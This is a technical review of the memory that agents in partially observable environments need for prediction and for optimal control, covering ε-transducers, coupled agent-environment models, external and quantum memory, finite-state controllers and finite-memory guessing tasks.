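Any model that gives the right probabilities will do. Rosas and colleagues show that one can always build such a model as a transducer, a machine whose current state and latest action determine the probabilities of the next outcome and the next state. POMDPs are one example. The full history could also serve as the state, although it would grow forever. Rosas and colleagues compare this model to Funes, a Borges character who cannot forget anything.

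A simple way to shrink a transducer is to merge states that behave alike, which computer scientists call bisimulation. States belong in the same group if, for every action, they give the same probability to each combination of outcome and next group. Merging them doesn't change anything the agent could observe.

Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and that sees only the colour of the top card. A deck of 13 cards has about 6.2 billion possible orders. If six of the cards are red and seven are black, merging all the orders that look the same to the robot leaves 1,716.

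The 1,716 states are enough to simulate the deck, but a predictor needs more, because a robot that has just shuffled doesn't know the order. The ε-transducer also needs a state for each partly known order, which brings the total to 3,431. Rosas and colleagues give a much lower figure, roughly 13², because they argue that the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. Those numbers are enough during the first pass through the deck. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so a perfect predictor must also remember the order.

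### Where merging stops

Merging states that behave alike doesn't always produce the smallest model. Cakir and colleagues describe a machine with three states. One always outputs b, and another always outputs c. The third outputs b or c with equal probability, then moves to the state that always gives that output. No two of these states behave alike, so none can be merged. But the third is equivalent to choosing one of the other two by a coin flip, so a simulation can do without it.

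Rosas and colleagues detect this kind of redundancy with the canonical dimension. Each test has a list of n probabilities, one for each of the model's hidden states. The canonical dimension d is the largest number of these lists that are linearly independent, which is 2 for the three-state machine. Rosas and colleagues prove that if d equals n, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same behaviour.

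This lower bound needs a condition on how the environment can start. If the hidden bit starts at 0 and there is no flip action, the model with two states still has a canonical dimension of 2, but a single state that always shows 0 would look the same to the agent. The bound holds if the smaller model has to match the original from every possible starting distribution. Cakir and colleagues, whom Rosas and colleagues cite for the proof, define equivalence this way. The rank of the system dynamics matrix doesn't have this problem, because its rows include only histories that can occur, so the rank in this example is 1.

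When d is less than n, a smaller model is always possible if we allow negative "probabilities", which Rosas and colleagues call quasi-probabilities. For the two-bit card, we can use three states, one for each of the cards 00, 10 and 01. We then represent the card 11 by giving the states for 10 and 01 a weight of 1 each and the state for 00 a weight of −1, so that the weights add up to one. The chance that the first bit is 1 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the chance that it is 0 is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as they should be. The second bit works the same way.

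The weights are useful for calculating probabilities, but nobody can sample from such a model, that is, run it to generate one possible course of events, because a simulation can't put the world into a state with probability −1. Having fewer states also doesn't reduce the number of situations that a predictor must distinguish. With the ten-bit card, the quasi-probability model has 11 states instead of 1,024, which makes the matrices much smaller. But it still needs a different set of weights for each of the 1,024 cards, so if all the cards are equally likely, the predictor has to remember 10 bits.

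### Why predictive models lead to the ε-transducer

Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state contains no information about the future beyond what the history provides. The hidden letters are not a predictive model of the symbols they produce, because the latest letter can contain information about future symbols that the observer cannot get from past ones. A model whose states are the observer's beliefs about that letter is predictive.

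For predictive models, merging always leads to the same result. The state adds nothing to what can be predicted from the history, so any state the model can be in after a history must give the same predictions as that history. Merging all states with the same predictions therefore leaves exactly one group for each causal state. Rosas and colleagues use this to prove that every predictive model reduces to the ε-transducer, making it the smallest predictive model.

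So two agents that predict perfectly could start with very different theories of how their environment works, but they would have the same model once each had merged its equivalent states. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent will merge these states, and it doesn't cover agents that predict imperfectly or need to predict only what matters for reward.

The predictive model may still contain linear redundancy, as it does for the hidden bit with an unknown start. The state "unknown" is an equal mixture of the other two, so a simulation could replace it with a coin flip between them. Removing the state makes the model smaller but no longer predictive, and an agent can't do without it because it would then have to act as if it knew the result of the coin flip.

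### Compact models and interpretable ones

Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose, and that designers have to trade compactness against interpretability. Quasi-probability models are the most compact, but their states don't correspond to possible conditions of the world. An ordinary transducer may need many more states, but someone testing an agent can run it and follow what happens, and its states can represent real conditions, such as the order of colours in the deck. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary transducer.

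The ε-transducer can be larger still, with infinitely many states even when the environment has only two hidden ones. But an agent could use its own history to work out which state the transducer is in, so the model shows what the agent could learn about the environment. That makes it the most useful of these models for studying what an agent knows.

The paper's results about size are mathematical, but it has no corresponding measure of interpretability. Its argument about interpretability depends on whether someone can sample from a model and say what the states mean. The trade-off applies to models that reproduce the environment exactly, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

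Tracing a bad outcome back to its causes is easiest with a model that can run backwards, but some environments don't allow such a model. For example, if each observation repeats the agent's previous action, then in reverse the observation would come before the action that determines it. One can still use Bayes' rule to estimate which earlier states were likely, but the estimates may not form a model that generates the same behaviour.

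## Does the demand depend on the agent as well as the environment?

The ε-transducer gives the right predictions for every sequence of actions, including sequences that a particular agent would never carry out. To predict only what happens while that agent is acting, a much smaller model may be enough. Baltieri and colleagues separate three things that one could model:

- the environment: which observations follow, given any sequence of actions
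- the agent: which actions follow, given any sequence of observations
- the two coupled together: which actions and observations actually occur

The same rule defines the causal states in each case, but it groups histories differently because the predictions are about different things. The coupled pair has no outside input, so its model is an ordinary ε-machine whose symbols are action-observation pairs.

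### Resetting and holding a hidden bit

In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can "reset" the bit, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or "hold" it, which leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability. Let this probability be 15 percent, which makes holding the bit equivalent to listening for the tiger.

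As with the tiger, a run of identical readings gives a new belief at every step. If p is the probability that the bit is 1, the chance that another hold would give a reading of 1 is

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p

This differs for every p, so every belief is a separate causal state. Since an agent could hold the bit indefinitely, the environment has infinitely many causal states.

Now suppose the agent is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of internal memory states, in this case three. It resets the bit and then holds it once. If the hold gives a reading of 0, it resets the bit again. If the reading is 1, it holds the bit a second time and then resets it whatever the second reading is. The three memory states are also the agent's causal states. The two holding states produce the same action, but after a reading of 1, the first leads to another hold and the second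 to a reset.

The controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row, so only a few beliefs can arise. The coupled process has five causal states:

| Controller's next action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Irrelevant | 0.50 | 40% |
| First hold, after a reading of 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 20% |
| First hold, after a reading of 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 20% |
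| Second hold, after readings of 1 and 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 15% |
| Second hold, after readings of 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |

The entropy of these five states is about 2.1 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the controller's own three.

Neither the environment model nor the joint model is a simplified version of the other, because each merges histories that the other separates. When the controller is about to reset the bit, the belief can have any of five values between 0.03 and 0.99. The environment model has to separate these values, because some other agent might hold the bit instead. The joint model merges them, because the reset is certain to erase the bit. But a belief of 0.85 can arise just before a hold or just before a reset. The environment model merges these two cases, because the environment would respond to any given action in the same way in both. The joint model separates them,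 because the controller is about to act differently in each.

### Leaving out what the agent would never do

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment, which covers only what the agent might do. After a given history, an action is supported if the agent has some chance of taking it. For supported actions, the restricted model gives the usual probabilities of each observation. An unsupported action produces a failure symbol and sends the model to a sink, a state it never leaves, where every action produces the failure symbol. In the example, the restricted model has six states, the five in the table plus the sink. Restricting the agent's model in the same way adds only a sink, giving four states, because the noisy readings can come in any order.

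The main theorem is that the restricted model is a coarsening of the joint one. Apart from the sink, each of its states consists of one or more joint causal states. To see why, note that the joint causal state fixes the probability of every future sequence of actions and observations. The restricted model's probability for observation o after a supported action a is

Pr(a and then o) / Pr(a)

The joint causal state determines both probabilities, so two histories in the same joint state are also in the same restricted state. The restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model, and anyone with the joint model can construct it without knowing anything else about the environment. In the reset-and-hold example, the coarsening doesn't merge any states.

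The restricted model can be larger than the full environment model. When the robot repeats a routine of 1,000 different steps in an unresponsive room, the room has one causal state, but the restricted model has 1,001 because it has to track which single action is supported at each point in the routine. If the robot had a small chance of taking any action at any step, every action would be supported and the 1,000 ordinary states would merge into one, although the joint process would still have 1,000.

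Very rare actions can also change the result. If the controller for the hidden bit takes the opposite action once in a million steps, any number of holds in a row is possible, so the joint model and the restricted model both have infinitely many states. The statistical complexity of the joint process rises from about 2.1 to 2.9 bits. Nearly all the increase comes from the five beliefs that can precede a reset. Like the two states of the perturbed coin, these beliefs now lead to slightly different predictions and so count as separate states.

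### Reading a compact representation

Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict recordings of the three-state controller and finds that it has learned the five joint states. Its predictions are as good as the history allows, but it has not learned how the environment works in general. If another agent held the bit at a point where the controller would have reset it, the correct chance of reading a 1 could be anything from 0.17 to 0.85, depending on the history. The network treats all these histories alike, so it cannot give the correct chance for each one.

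Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may describe only the agent and environment acting together. Such a representation is therefore not evidence that the environment is simple, or that the network that learned it could predict the results of a different policy. Finding out would require testing the network on actions that the recorded agent avoided.

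Baltieri and colleagues also recommend settling what a network's internal state is a state of before asking whether it is a belief. A state sufficient to predict observations may not be sufficient to predict the agent's own actions, which matters if self-models are a route to situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). Their argument rests on theorems and a worked example, and they leave its application to trained networks to future work.

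### Storing information outside the agent

An agent can need less internal memory if it stores information in its surroundings. Suppose the corridor of the T-maze is two cells wide, and the agent can see which lane it is in. If it takes the north lane after a north sign and the south lane after a south sign, its position at the junction shows which sign it saw. It can then turn correctly without remembering anything, so the control demand falls from one bit to zero.

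Predicting the rewards for every possible sequence of actions still requires remembering the sign, because an agent that switched lanes at random could not infer the sign from its lane. But if an agent always keeps to the correct lane, its own habit ensures that the lane matches the sign, so it can predict its rewards from the current observation alone.

Marks and notes work in a similar way. Martin and colleagues give the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. They define an artifact as an observation that can occur only if some other observation came before it. A folded page is an artifact because the reader must have seen the page unfolded earlier. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about the next observation. The theorem counts observations, so it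 doesn't show how many bits a mark saves, and it applies only when the mark leaves no doubt about the past.

In their clearest experiment on external memory, agents left a fading trail as they moved around a grid. The agents received a reward only for reaching the goal, not for using the trail. Even so, agents with 256 weights per action and a trail did at least as well as larger agents without one. At 400 weights, the evidence was not statistically significant.

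In the same series of experiments, a fixed set of landmarks let agents with 256 weights match agents with 400. The landmarks contained no information about where the agent had been, so some of the benefit probably came from making places easier to tell apart. A trail does this too, which makes it hard to say how much of its effect was due to memory.

How much internal memory an agent needs also depends on what counts as part of the agent. An agent that writes everything down in a notebook may need very little memory if the notebook counts as part of the environment, but if it counts as part of the agent, everything the agent needs from it is included in the agent's memory.

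### How the body can simplify control

The body can do some of the controller's work. An extreme case is the Passive Dynamic Walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no controller. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) calculates how small a controller can be when the body and its surroundings limit what can happen. For example, a robot's knee can only move to a neighbouring position in one time step, so many different policies result in the same movement, and the controller needs to be able to produce only one of them.

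They define the embodied behaviour dimension d as the number of independent ways in which changing the policy can change the behaviour. For one type of neural network, they prove that the following number of hidden units is always enough:

(number of different sensor readings that occur) + d − 1

They tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with twelve joints. Each joint had a sensor with 16 levels, allowing about 280 trillion combined readings. While the robot walked, 63 of these readings made up 80 percent of the data, and d was 3, so 65 hidden units should be enough. A network that could represent every possible policy for the same sensors and motors would need more than 10²⁶ hidden units.

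Montúfar and colleagues trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units. The best distance walked in 30 seconds came close to the 20.6-metre target at about 65 units, as predicted. Much of the saving comes from requiring only one way of walking, which produces few of the possible readings. The figure of 63 also depends on the 80 percent cut-off, which the team chose by judgement before seeing the test results.

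The theorem is about the size of a controller that reacts only to its current sensor readings, so it doesn't measure memory directly. But the experiment shows how a body can replace memory. The program that generated the original gait stepped through a cycle of 50 motor commands without using the sensors, so it had to keep track of its place in the cycle, which takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits. The trained networks carried nothing over from one time step to the next, because the joint angles provided the information they needed.

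Learning to use the body may require a more complex controller than using it does. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) simulated agents that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Each agent had two wall sensors and a controller with two binary nodes. Langer and Ay measured how strongly the nodes influenced each other over time. In agents that had to learn how their environment worked, this measure started high and fell as they succeeded, while in less successful agents it stayed high. When the nodes could not influence each other, few agents learned the task. The simulations are very simple and the measure is not a count of memory bits, but the results suggest that a controller just large enough to perform a behaviour may be too small to learn it.

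### Quantum memory

The memory states discussed so far can all be told apart perfectly. Quantum states can overlap, which means no measurement can reliably tell them apart. A set of overlapping states has lower entropy than a set of fully distinguishable states with the same probabilities, so it takes less memory to store.

*Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (Elliott, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows how an agent can exploit this. The agent's inputs and outputs are ordinary symbols, and only its memory is quantum. Two memory states can overlap if no sequence of future inputs is certain to make the agent behave differently depending on which state it started in. Quantum memory saves nothing in the T-maze, because an agent that always turns correctly must act differently after a north sign than after a south sign.

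A quantum agent can need less memory than a classical one for some strategies, such as acting as a clock that ticks at random intervals and restarts when it receives a reset signal. The agent has to track the time since the last tick or reset. A classical agent needs about one more bit each time the time steps are halved, so its memory grows without limit as the clock becomes more precise. Elliott and colleagues show that for many such clocks a quantum agent's memory stays finite, because it can store similar times as overlapping quantum states.

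Quantum memory can even change which of two strategies requires more memory. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, compare two agents that simulate particle detectors. In one of their cases, a particle arrives with probability 0.8 at each step. Alice's detector always reports correctly, but one step late. Bob's detector reports immediately but misses half of the particles, and after each detection it is blind for one step. Each agent needs two memory states. Alice has to remember whether a particle just arrived, and Bob whether his detector is blind. The entropies of their memories are:

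| | Classical memory | Quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Bob | 0.86 bits | 0.52 bits |

Bob's strategy requires more memory than Alice's if both use classical memory, but less if both use quantum memory. Quantum memory doesn't reduce Alice's requirement because her next report is certain to reveal which state she was in. It reduces Bob's because his detector may report nothing in either state, so the two states can overlap in quantum memory. With particles arriving at this rate, the order of the two requirements reverses whenever Bob's detector misses between 30 and 68 percent of them.

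Kechrimparis and colleagues prove that, with either kind of memory, an agent must store at least as much information as its past shares with its future outputs once the future inputs are known. This shared information is the counterpart of excess entropy for a process that responds to inputs.

These results matter for how memory demand is defined, but not for present AI systems, which run on classical hardware. Statistical complexity is the minimum only for classical memory, so ranking strategies by it assumes that the memory is classical. The quantum reduction is in entropy, which is the relevant measure when many agents run in parallel and share a memory. A single agent following Bob's strategy would still need a two-state system, a qubit instead of a bit.

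## How much memory does it take to act well?

An agent that only has to earn the best reward can ignore much of what a predictor must track. In a T-maze with ten identical corridor cells, a predictor must know both the sign's direction and its own position. This gives 2 × 10 = 20 causal states in the corridor, or up to 4.3 bits. The best controller needs only two memory states, "north" and "south", or one bit.

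Doubling the length of the corridor adds one bit to the predictive demand and nothing to the control demand, so the gap between them has no upper limit. The tiger problem has infinitely many causal states, but an agent needs only five memory states to follow the best policy. These states record how many more sounds it has heard on one side than the other, from two more on the left to two more on the right.

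These counts follow the definition in *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019), where a finite-state controller chooses each action based on its memory state and the latest observation. If the action depended only on the memory state, the T-maze controller would need four states, because walking and turning would require different states.

### Information states

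When can an agent safely replace its history with something smaller? Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a sufficient condition. Suppose the agent keeps an internal state z and updates it after each action and observation. Then z is an information state if, for every action the agent might take next,

- z gives the expected reward as accurately as the whole history does
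- z gives the probabilities of its own next value as accurately as the whole history does

An agent with an information state can plan as if z were the state of the world. Let γ be the discount factor, the number below 1 by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. The value of taking action a is

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ × Σ P(z′ | z, a) V(z′), summed over all z′

where r is the expected reward, P(z′ | z, a) is the probability that z′ comes next, and V(z′) is the value of the best action in z′. Sinha and Mahajan state that choosing the action with the highest Q is as good as any policy that uses the full history. The two conditions make this work together. The state z gives the next reward and the probabilities of the next state, that state gives the reward after it, and so on.

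The belief state is an information state, but smaller ones may exist because an information state doesn't have to predict observations that are irrelevant to reward. Suppose a lamp in the T-maze flashes on every seventh step. The agent can wait by bumping into a wall, so it can be in any cell at any point in the lamp's cycle, and the 20 causal states become 140. An information state can leave out the lamp, which brings the number back to 20.

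An information state needs more than two memory states here, however. The sign's direction and the current view aren't enough to work out the chance that the next step will reach the junction, so they fail the second condition. An information state must contain enough to work out the reward from any plan, such as "walk four steps and then turn north", but the two-state controller never compares such plans. An information state therefore guarantees that an agent can act optimally, but the agent may be able to do so with less.

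In a Brown University report, *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, Ivanov (2025) distinguishes three standards for a memory. It can preserve the model (the probabilities of the next observation and the expected reward), the value of each action, or only the best achievable reward. A memory that meets one standard also meets the ones after it. In the T-maze, if the agent discounts later rewards, the value of walking on rises as the junction gets closer. The agent would need to know its position to give that value exactly, but it doesn't need the exact value to know that it should walk on.

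### Grouping histories by the best decision

A more direct approach is to group histories that call for the same decision. Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, considers someone who must decide whether to put equipment outdoors. It earns 1 if it is outside in the sun and loses 2 if it is outside in the rain. Keeping it indoors loses 1 if the sun shines and costs nothing if it rains. If the chance of sun is p, the average payoffs are

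outdoors: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

indoors: −p

so putting the equipment out is better whenever p is above one half.

Brodu's decisional states merge causal states that have the same best choices and the same expected payoff. Two histories that give the same 80 percent chance of sun tomorrow but different chances for the day after are merged if only tomorrow's weather affects the payoff. A history that gives a 90 percent chance has the same best choice but stays separate, because its expected payoff is 0.7 instead of 0.4. Brodu defines decisional complexity as the entropy of the decisional states. It can't exceed the statistical complexity, since merging states never increases their entropy.

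Decisional complexity can still be higher than the control demand. Suppose an observer of the even process earns a point for each correct guess of the next symbol. Guessing 1 is certain to be right when a pair of 1s is incomplete, and is as good as guessing 0 otherwise. The observer can therefore guess 1 every time and be right two thirds of the time, and more memory would not improve this. The control demand is zero, although perfect prediction requires 0.918 bits and unlimited look-back. The two causal states remain separate decisional states because their expected payoffs differ, at 1 and 0.5.

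Decisional complexity can also underestimate the memory needed to act well. Walking is the best action throughout the T-maze corridor, so grouping histories by the best current action would merge the "north" histories with the "south" ones, and the agent would reach the junction without knowing which way to turn. A usable memory has to hold enough information for its own updates as well as for the current decision. Brodu acknowledges that decisional states lose the Markov property, meaning that the current state no longer contains all the information from the past that helps predict the next one. Tracking them may require also running the ε-machine. Brodu also assumes that decisions don't change the system, which is reasonable for the weather but not for a maze.

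### A counter that no merging can produce

Giving each causal state its own memory state is always enough for optimal action. A designer could then merge memory states when the distinction between them doesn't affect the agent's actions or later updates, which leaves a coarser grouping of the causal states that still supports its own updates. Ivanov found a task where the smallest controller has fewer memory states than any such grouping that acts optimally.

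The agent sees five symbols, each 0 or 1, and then a signal to answer. The correct answer is "high" if at least three of the symbols were 1s and "low" otherwise. A counter with four states solves the task. It starts at 0, goes up by one at each 1, and stops at 3.

No smaller memory works, because after three symbols the count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and for any two of these counts, some pair of final symbols makes the correct answers differ. For example, if the last two symbols are 1 and 0, a count of 1 ends at 2, which is low, and a count of 2 ends at 3, which is high.

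The causal states track the time as well, because the future includes when the signal will appear. They also merge counts once the difference can no longer affect the answer:

| Symbols seen | Counts with the same future | Causal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 1 |
| 1 | {0}, {1} | 2 |
| 2 | {0}, {1}, {2} | 3 |
| 3 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | 4 |
| 4 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 3 |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} | 2 |

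There are 15 causal states before the signal. Suppose a designer could merge them into an optimal memory with four states and a fixed rule that computes the next memory state from the current one and the new symbol. This leads to a contradiction:

1. After three symbols, the four causal states must stay separate, so all four memory states are in use.
2. After four symbols, there are only three causal states. Histories in the same causal state share a memory state, so at most three memory states are in use.
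3. The fourth symbol can be 0 or 1 in any of the four memory states. This covers every input the rule can receive, so the rule has at most three possible results.
4. The same rule has to produce all four memory states when the third symbol arrives, which is impossible.

The counter avoids the contradiction because it separates histories that have identical futures. After 0000 or 0001 the answer is certain to be "low", so both histories are in the same causal state, but the counter is at 0 after one and at 1 after the other. The distinction is useless by then, but the counter keeps it because moving from 0 to 1 is essential earlier on and the counter doesn't record how many symbols have passed.

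If the update rule could change from step to step, four memory states would also be enough to hold the causal states, since no more than four occur at any one time. With a fixed rule, the agent doesn't need memory for a clock, but it keeps some unnecessary distinctions. If the symbols are fair coin flips, the counter's state after four symbols has an entropy of 1.81 bits, while the causal state, which has three possible values at that point, has an entropy of 1.58 bits.

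This is consistent with the proof that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model, because the counter can't predict when the signal will come. But it means that finding the causal states first and then simplifying them can miss the smallest controller, and that a trained network that separates histories with identical futures isn't necessarily wasting memory.

### Choosing at random instead of remembering

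An agent without memory can sometimes make up for part of the loss by choosing at random. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, included such policies in the search for good ones. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, give an example in which the world has n hidden states that all look the same, and each state has one correct action. The correct action earns 1 and moves the world to a random state. Any other action costs 1 and changes nothing. With ten states, the results are:

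| Policy | Memory states | Long-run share of correct actions | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 1 | 0% | −1 |
| A random action each time | 1 | 10% | −0.8 |
| Each action in turn | 10 | 18% | −0.64 |

An agent that always takes the same action gets stuck as soon as the world enters a state where that action is wrong. An agent that chooses at random eventually gets out. Trying each action in turn is better still, because the agent doesn't repeat a failed action before trying the others, but it has to remember its place in the cycle.

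Montúfar and colleagues also describe a maze where two cells look identical but the agent must go east in one and west in the other. A memoryless agent that always makes the same choice in those cells loops without ever reaching the reward, while one that chooses at random eventually reaches it.

They prove a limit on how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs. Such a policy is a table of probabilities, one for each combination of observation and action. A policy with no randomness has one nonzero entry per observation. Some best memoryless policy has at most this many more:

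(number of ambiguous observations) × (number of actions − 1)

An observation is ambiguous if more than one hidden state can produce it. The maze has ten observations, two of them ambiguous, and four actions, so at most 16 of the 40 entries need to be above zero. The limit doesn't depend on the rewards, and for some environments no smaller limit would hold.

Sinha and Mahajan show that if a policy can depend on the time step, some policy without randomness is at least as good as any policy with it. Going through the ten actions in turn is an example of a policy that depends on the time step and uses no randomness.

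A clock can also help where randomness doesn't. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent moves along a row of cells and chooses between two actions in each. The correct action earns 1 and takes it to the next cell, while the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The pattern of correct actions is fixed, but the observations don't show which one comes next. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with a clock can follow the pattern perfectly and earn a total of 10. The best memoryless policy without randomness gets two actions right, then one wrong, and starts again, which earns about 4. Randomising hardly changes that total. But a clock is a form of memory, and it needs another bit each time the length of the run doubles.

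Randomness in the memory updates can also reduce the number of states needed. Ivanov proves that if rewards are bounded, a memory without randomness can come as close as desired to the performance of a randomised one. His construction adds a clock and, with a discount factor of 0.95, uses about 300 states to match a randomised two-state memory to within a hundredth of the largest possible one-step reward. This is an upper limit, and many tasks will need far fewer. A figure for control demand should specify whether the agent may randomise and whether it has a clock that doesn't count towards its memory.

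### How often standard problems need memory

Researchers designed the T-maze to require memory, but many of the problems they use to test planning methods require little. *Learning Policies with External Memory* observes that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, tested this on 28 standard problems, each limited to 20 steps. They computed the best memoryless policy, or the best they could find within an hour, and compared it with an upper bound on what any policy could earn. They report that the memoryless policy came within 20 percent of the bound on 60 percent of the problems, but their detailed results show that it did so on 20 of the 28, or 71 percent, including three with no gap.

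The comparison with an upper bound may make memoryless policies look worse than they are, because the best policy with memory may not reach the bound either. On the other hand, Cohen and Parmentier let the policies depend on the time step without counting the memory needed to track it, which is up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. Most of the problems also have fewer than 20 hidden states, so the results may not carry over to larger tasks.

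The tiger problem was the worst case, with a gap of 122 percent. A memoryless agent can use only the latest sound, which is too unreliable to justify opening a door, so it does better to keep listening and never open one. A good average across the problems is therefore little help in judging whether a particular task requires memory.

### Finding the minimum

Control demand is difficult to compute, partly because the best achievable reward is itself hard to find. Cohen and Parmentier trace the main results to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), Madani and colleagues (1999) and Littman (1994):

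- With a limited number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, provided that the number of steps is no larger than the description of the problem. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of working memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time.
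- With unlimited steps and discounted rewards, deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward is undecidable. No algorithm can give the right answer for every POMDP.
- Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

For a fixed number of memory states, finding the best controller without randomness is a finite search. A controller assigns an action and a next memory state to each combination of memory state and observation, so with k memory states, A actions and Z observations, there are (A × k) to the power (k × Z) possible controllers. For a T-maze with four actions and four observations, that is about 17 million controllers with two memory states and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with four. Solving a set of linear equations gives each controller's expected reward.

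The harder part is to show that no larger controller would do better. This can make control demand undecidable, as a simple construction shows. The construction uses any POMDP and a target reward c. Before the POMDP starts, the agent sees a password, north or south, which is then hidden. The agent can then decline to play and receive exactly c, or enter the POMDP by giving the password. A wrong password earns much less than c.

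If no policy for the original POMDP earns more than c, declining is optimal and requires no memory. If some policy earns more, every optimal policy enters and must remember the password. An algorithm that could always determine whether an optimal agent needs any memory would therefore also determine whether some policy earns more than c, which is undecidable.

Accepting a small error removes this obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards after step 149 add up to less than a hundredth of the largest possible one-step reward. A search can therefore leave them out, estimate the best achievable reward from a finite number of steps, and try larger and larger controllers until one comes close enough. The search always ends, but the number of controllers grows so quickly with their size that the search is practical only for small problems.

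## What is lost when an agent has too little memory?

Control demand is the amount of memory beyond which more brings no more reward. An agent with less may lose almost nothing or almost everything, so the whole curve of best achievable performance against memory size is often more useful. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) derives this curve exactly for a simple guessing task. No finite memory is fully sufficient for the task, but a few bits are enough to do well.

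### Guessing a hidden bit from noisy cues

In one version of the task, a fair coin sets a hidden bit once and for all. The agent then receives an endless series of independent cues, each correct 60 percent of the time, and guesses the bit after every cue. An agent that could count the cues would eventually be almost certain of the answer. But this agent has only m memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them, and its guess depends only on its current state. Its lowest possible long-run error rate is

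1 / (1 + 1.5^(m − 1))

where 1.5 is the odds that a cue is right, 0.6/0.4. With two states, this gives 40 percent, which is no better than repeating the latest cue.

The formula reflects a limit on how much evidence a memory state can represent. Suppose the states form a row, and the agent moves up one after a cue of 1 and down one after a cue of 0. In the long run, it moves from state i to state i + 1 as often as it moves back. If the hidden bit is 1, cues of 1 are 1.5 times as common as cues of 0, so the agent spends 1.5 times as long in state i + 1 as in state i. If the bit is 0, it spends 1.5 times as long in state i as in state i + 1. Each step up therefore multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 1.5², or 2.25.

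The odds change by a factor of 2.25^(m − 1) from one end of the row to the other. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) outlines Hellman and Cover's proof that no other arrangement of states can do better. By symmetry, the odds in favour of the agent's guess are 1.5^(m − 1) to 1 at either end, and the formula gives the corresponding chance that the guess is wrong.

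To reach this error rate, the agent would have to spend all its time at the two ends, because the odds are worse in the middle. A simple counter, which moves at every cue and stops at the ends, spends too long in the middle. According to a formula in Hellman (1972), *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, a four-state counter is wrong 31 percent of the time, while the limit is 23 percent.

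In Hellman and Cover's solution, an agent in an end state leaves it only with some small probability when a cue points the other way. If that probability is 1 percent, the four-state agent's error rate falls to 23.0 percent, just above the exact limit of 22.9 percent. This doesn't weaken the evidence that each state represents, because the probability is the same whichever value the bit has.

The probability can't be zero, or the agent would stay forever at whichever end it reached first. An agent starting from one of the two middle states would then be wrong 37 percent of the time on average. The agent can therefore get as close to the limit as it likes without reaching it, but getting closer takes longer. With a probability of 1 percent, an agent at the wrong end stays there for about 167 cues on average.

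The table shows how the error rate falls as memory grows. The last column uses Hellman and Cover's more general formula for a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9.

| Memory states | Bits | Limit, fair coin | Simple counter, fair coin | Limit, 9:1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% | 31% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

At 9:1 odds, an agent that ignores the cues and always guesses 1 is wrong 10 percent of the time. An agent with two or three memory states can't do better, because the evidence it can represent is never strong enough to overturn the initial odds. The first bit of memory doesn't help here and the third helps most, so the benefit of one extra bit is a poor guide to the benefit of the next.

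### Randomness, clocks and changing bits

Randomness saves little memory in the fair-coin task. A simple non-random counter with 2(m − 1) states matches the limit for m states, so it needs less than one extra bit. Hellman proved that for any problem of this kind, a non-random rule needs at most a fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory, but that number depends on the problem. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any memory size there are problems where every non-random rule of that size does barely better than chance, while a random rule with two states is almost always right.

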